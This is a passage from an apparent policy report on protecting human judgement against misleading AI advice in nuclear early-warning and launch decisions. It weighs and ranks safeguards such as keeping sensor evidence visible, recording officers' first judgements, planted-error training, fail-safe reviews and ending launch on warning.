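Officers may not have time to read the evidence. An officer who has three minutes and needs ten seconds per item can read only 18 items. If software chooses those 18, it again controls what she sees. Designers could reduce this problem with a fixed rule, such as always showing any working sensor that should have detected a launch but did not. A language model's written explanation would be a poor substitute for the evidence, because it might be plausible without reflecting how the software reached its score.

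Keeping a display's sources visible would give officers more to read, which would take seconds from the time available for a launch decision. Inspectors could replay old alarms to check what officers saw. None of the experiments on deference compared a display that keeps its sources visible with one that fuses them, so the argument for visible sources rests mainly on how past errors happened.

### Protecting the officer's own judgement

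An officer could also record her own judgement before seeing the software's assessment. She would look at the sensor data for perhaps 45 seconds and enter "attack", "fault" or "unsure" with a reason. Her entry and the software's assessment would then both go to her superiors, even if she changed her mind after seeing the assessment.

Her first answer could be valuable evidence. Suppose she recognises 90 per cent of real attacks and 80 per cent of false alarms, and her mistakes are independent of the software's. If she enters "fault" and the software gives a 94 per cent chance of attack, the combined probability is about 66 per cent. A leader who required at least 91 per cent to launch would wait. If the officer deferred to the software and nobody had kept her first answer, the leader would see only the software's 94 per cent.

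The aircraft experiments cannot show how much it would help to have people answer before they receive advice, because every participant did so. Many still changed their answers after receiving the advice, which suggests that answering first is not enough to stop people deferring. This is a good reason to preserve the original judgement.

The 45-second delay would be minor if leaders had 20 minutes to decide, since it would take up less than 4 per cent of that time. It would be serious in an attack from a nearby submarine, when leaders might have three and a quarter minutes if they acted on one kind of sensor, and the delay would use almost a quarter of them. The software could alert a second officer during the delay to avoid holding up the alarm.

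Officers might also protect themselves by always entering "unsure". Inspectors could spot this habit in time-stamped records, but commanders could stop it only by tolerating honest mistakes.

Planted errors would give officers practice at disagreeing with the software. Trainers would insert false tracks or faulty assessments into exercises and record who noticed them. The thesis experiment suggests this could help, since one visible failure apparently made people warier of the AI's next mistake.

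Trainers could also use the exercises to estimate the pass-on rate directly. If crews saw 60 planted false alarms and reported none as real attacks, the trainers could be about 95 per cent confident that the pass-on rate in those exercises was below 5 per cent. At one planted alarm per crew each month, reaching 60 would take five years with one crew or six months with ten, though pooling the results of ten crews assumes that they behave alike.

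The alarm of November 1979 began when a simulated attack appeared on live displays, so trainers should use isolated simulators. However, crews in a simulator may expect tricks, so the measured rate could be too low. They might also become suspicious enough to dismiss a real attack. Exercises should therefore include scenarios in which the attack is real but has odd features, so that an officer who rejects every warning also fails.

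*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo on military AI from the policy institute IAPS, recommends training commanders and technical staff as well as operators. Commanders need the training at least as much as operators do, since they may assume someone below them has checked a report.

### Testing and limits on permitted uses

Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the chance of an accidental launch below one in ten million a year and letting each state decide how to meet that limit. The idea comes from nuclear power, where by 1986 the American regulator had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. The regulator illustrates the approach with a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a rip-cord or an automatic device.

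To estimate the risk, analysts would multiply the chances of each failure that could lead to a launch. Suppose software generates false threat data once every ten years, the backup misses one in 100 of these errors, officers pass on one in ten of those it misses, and leaders launch in one in 100 of the cases that reach them. The annual risk would be one in a million, ten times the proposed limit. If officers trusted the software more and passed on half of the missed errors, the annual risk would rise to one in 200,000.

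Nobody could confirm such a limit from experience. It would take about 30 million years of operation without an accident to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk was below one in ten million a year. Estimates from models are also very uncertain. The top of Barrett and colleagues' range for the risk of inadvertent nuclear war was 350 times the bottom.

Saltini and Pan accept that the method has trouble with human and organisational factors, which are central to overtrust, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be useful because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate.

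It would be more practical to test whether a new program increases or reduces the number of false alarms that officers report as real. Such a test would not need an estimate of the total risk of nuclear war. It would have to include the officers, because a program can be accurate by itself and still make its users careless. But Jack Shanahan writes in an Arms Control Association article that no current simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis, and he calls exercises "crucial, yet insufficient".

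States could also restrict AI by task. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* advises against using it for automated retaliation. Lin (2025) sees opportunities for AI in planning and predictive maintenance. Su and colleagues suggest stricter standards for riskier systems, as in the EU's AI Act. Software that filters warning data should face the strictest standards, even if it looks routine.

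Su and colleagues also mention a shutdown mechanism like the one technology companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Such a switch would help more against software that acts by itself than against wrong advice, because someone would have to realise the advice was wrong before deciding to switch the software off.

Under strict limits, a state could lose some speed or accuracy, and Saltini and Pan expect states that feel strategically weaker to accept more risk in return for speed. The difficulty of verifying a limit would also depend on the task it covers. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have barred the use of government money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapon system. Auditors could enforce such a rule by tracing spending, but a similar ban on AI in threat assessment would be harder to apply because the same software may also serve missile defence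 and conventional forces.

### Fail-safe reviews

Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of nuclear and related systems. They are meant to make these systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Su and colleagues cite a review that the United States conducted in 2022 and say future reviews should consider technical failures in AI models and threats to information security.

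Williams also questions whether governments can still adequately test and validate the technology, as earlier reviews assumed they could. The European Leadership Network wants reviewers to ask whether anyone could corrupt the data or outputs, whether responsibility remains clear, and whether people can still interrupt automated processes. It wants states to repeat the reviews as the technology changes.

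The Rome Declaration, which a meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and others adopted in July 2026, calls for reviews to protect nuclear forces from "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI". That wording fits a hacked or rogue system better than one that mistakes sunlight for a missile launch. To protect human friction, reviewers would also need to trace each warning back to its sensors, count the people who could question it, and check how often they opened the source data. They could plant a fault in one input and see whether supposedly separate sources failed together.

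Such reviews could find weaknesses before an alarm exposed them. An outsider who examined NORAD's messages before June 1980 might have asked why routine line tests had the same format as real attack warnings.

A review's usefulness depends on how the government responds to it, and a command could hide problems from reviewers or ignore a secret report. The findings could also go out of date quickly. If reviewers came every five years and the software changed every three months, it would change about twenty times between reviews. Governments could respond by requiring a smaller review whenever anyone changes software in the warning chain, and by choosing reviewers from outside the command that operates it.

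A review would barely affect a state's ability to use its nuclear weapons when ordered, and a state could begin one without waiting for its rivals. The findings would be classified, but the state could publish a description of the method for other governments to read. A government could learn from a review which kinds of human friction it was losing, though the review would not add any friction by itself.

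### A second person's consent and lawful refusal

Safeguards could also require a leader to get another official's agreement before launching. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that commanders readily accept safeguards that authenticate their orders or limit the damage from a hacked command post, because these protect their own control. They often resist needing someone else's consent, and the leader whose power such a rule would limit usually has to approve the rule.

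Requiring a second official's consent to launch would add deliberation and could be a strong safeguard against a reckless leader. It would protect much less against bad advice if both officials relied on the same briefing. Suppose one false alarm in ten comes with a convincing briefing, after which each official would favour launching 90 per cent of the time, and that in the other nine each would do so only 1 per cent of the time. A president deciding alone would launch in about 10 per cent of false alarms. Requiring a second official's consent would reduce this to about 8 per cent. If the two officials' errors were independent, the figure would be about 1 per cent.

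The second official should therefore hear from different analysts, preferably ones using the channel without AI. That would take time, and an attack might kill the second official or cut communications. The state could name several substitutes, or waive the requirement once nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. A rule that covered only "first use" would not stop a president from launching alone on a false warning, because the president would believe the enemy had already fired. Requiring consent for any launch before a confirmed nuclear explosion would be safer.

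Lawful refusal further down the chain of command would offer less protection from bad advice. Missile crews do not see the warning data, and they might not consider a launch unlawful if it was ordered in the honest but mistaken belief that an attack was under way. If 3 per cent of crews refused a valid order, assured use would be only slightly weakened because the other 97 per cent would still fire, but those crews would also obey a mistaken order.

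A right to question the evidence would be more useful higher in the chain of command. Torges notes that military independence includes questioning an order that does not fit what a unit sees, as well as outright refusal. A law could require STRATCOM's commander to tell the president, before sending a launch order, whether the original sensor data supported the warning. Foreign governments could read the law, but they could not know whether a commander would speak up in a crisis.

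### Giving up launch on warning

A state that stopped relying on launch on warning would have time to discover that an alarm was false. Its leaders would plan to wait for nuclear explosions before launching, as Soviet leaders probably would have done in 1983. Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from prompt retaliation in general. Some could also de-alert their forces by adding physical steps that make a launch take longer. The European Leadership Network supports de-alerting because it preserves time to decide and reduces the pressure to act on a warning.

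This change would protect deliberation whatever had caused the mistake, including errors that fooled every officer and sensor. The advice would be no better, but a leader who received bad advice would not have to act on it within minutes.

If a warning of attack were real, a state that waited to respond might lose its silo-based missiles, its leaders and some of its communications, which could leave it less certain of being able to use its nuclear weapons. Submarines and durable communications are the main ways to reduce this risk. A state with few survivable weapons would have to improve its forces before it could safely wait.

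De-alerting could create another danger in a crisis. If both sides had removed warheads from their missiles, each might race to put them back for fear that the other would do so first. A state could avoid this race by leaving its missiles ready and changing only its plans, but its rivals could not verify that change. Removing warheads would be easier to verify.

Su and colleagues find that states seem to be holding more firmly to launch on warning and launch under attack, but they think concern about AI-generated inputs could provide an opening to discuss these policies. Even if states gave them up, a leader could still strike first because AI-assisted intelligence wrongly indicated that an enemy was preparing to attack. Kimball therefore also wants states to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

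### What states could do together

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is unusually hopeful about cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that armed forces adopt technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would remain relevant for years even if AI models changed much faster. Commercial standards and testing methods are also partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than classified programmes. It acknowledges that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

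Crisis channels are the most familiar measure. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and in 2013 agreed on a link for cyber incidents. Su and colleagues propose similar links for AI-related operations and think one could be especially relevant to India and Pakistan, because deepfakes and disinformation spread widely during their conflict in May 2025. An authenticated line would at least let a leader confirm that a message was real.

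A hotline call cannot settle whether an attack is under way, because an attacker would also deny it. Advance notice of launches and exercises is more useful. The 1995 Norwegian rocket launch showed that this notice must also reach radar operators, and linking launch notices to their displays would help more than adding another hotline between leaders.

Shared definitions would make it harder for governments to promise human control and mean different things by it. Two states could begin by defining who must examine the original sensor data before a warning goes to the leadership. Su and colleagues report that some officials from states without nuclear weapons dislike the principle of human control because it might seem to legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their objections led the United States to drop the principle from its 2023 declaration on military AI. A definition limited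 to warning procedures might attract less opposition, since it need not imply that any launch is acceptable.

Governments could also exchange information about failures. Kimball proposes regular reports to a standing group of government experts and, in a later article, independent audits. Rivals have an interest in such exchanges because each is safer if the other does not mistake sunlight or a research rocket for an attack. But details of a failure could help an enemy fool the sensors, so states could start with old faults that engineers have already corrected, and share testing methods without revealing the exact settings of their warning systems.

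Su and colleagues also suggest rules for military behaviour, modelled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The rules could cover the use of AI to track submarines, which Australia, Britain and the United States planned to test on sonar data in the Pacific. Leaders who fear losing their submarines have less reason to wait after a warning, so such rules could also support restraint in the command centre.

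Messmer wants all nuclear-armed states to discuss AI in renewed talks on strategic stability. Su and colleagues consider a dedicated forum unrealistic because of poor relations and unequal technology, and think existing groups are a better place to start. The group of five recognised nuclear powers could discuss incident reports and AI assessments fairly soon, but it excludes the other four nuclear-armed states.

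### Ranking the measures by how directly they address advice

The table starts with the measures that most directly affect the advice people receive or how they judge it. Those lower down mainly limit the consequences of bad advice or prevent automatic launch.

| Measure | Friction it protects | Cost to assured use | Who could check it | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence beside the assessment | Doubt; deliberation | Seconds | Own inspectors | How past errors happened |
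| 2. Warning channel without AI | Doubt; procedural checks | Low, unless both channels must agree | Own inspectors | Alarms of 1979 and 1980 |
| 3. First judgement recorded | Doubt | Up to a minute | Own inspectors | Reasoning |
| 4. Planted errors | Doubt | Crews may dismiss a real attack | Own inspectors | One small experiment |
| 5. Ban on AI recommendations | Deliberation | Low at first, higher in a long war | Own inspectors, in part | One small experiment |
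| 6. Testing and limits on use | Doubt; procedural checks | Some lost speed or accuracy | Own inspectors | Nuclear power regulation |
| 7. Fail-safe reviews | All kinds, indirectly | Very low | Own reviewers; rivals can read the method | Reasoning |
| 8. Second person's consent | Deliberation | Delay, or loss of the second official | Rivals can read the law | Reasoning |
| 9. Cooperative measures | Doubt; deliberation | Low | Each side, in part | The 1995 alarm |
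| 10. End to launch on warning | Deliberation | Possible loss of silo-based missiles | Rivals, if the hardware changes | Soviet practice in 1983 |
| 11. Lawful refusal | Refusal | Low if few refuse | Rivals can read the law | Reasoning |
| 12. AI disconnected from launch authority | None that bad advice removes | Very low | Own inspectors | Reasoning |

The first four safeguards work best together. A first judgement is worth much less if AI has already filtered the data, and officers learn little from planted errors if the display gives them no way to find those errors.

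Ending launch on warning ranks tenth because it would leave the advice unchanged, but it could prevent more mistaken launches than any measure ranked above it. It would require a president to accept that the silo-based missiles might be lost. A government could begin the first four measures, which would change screens, records and training, without a treaty or a new nuclear strategy.
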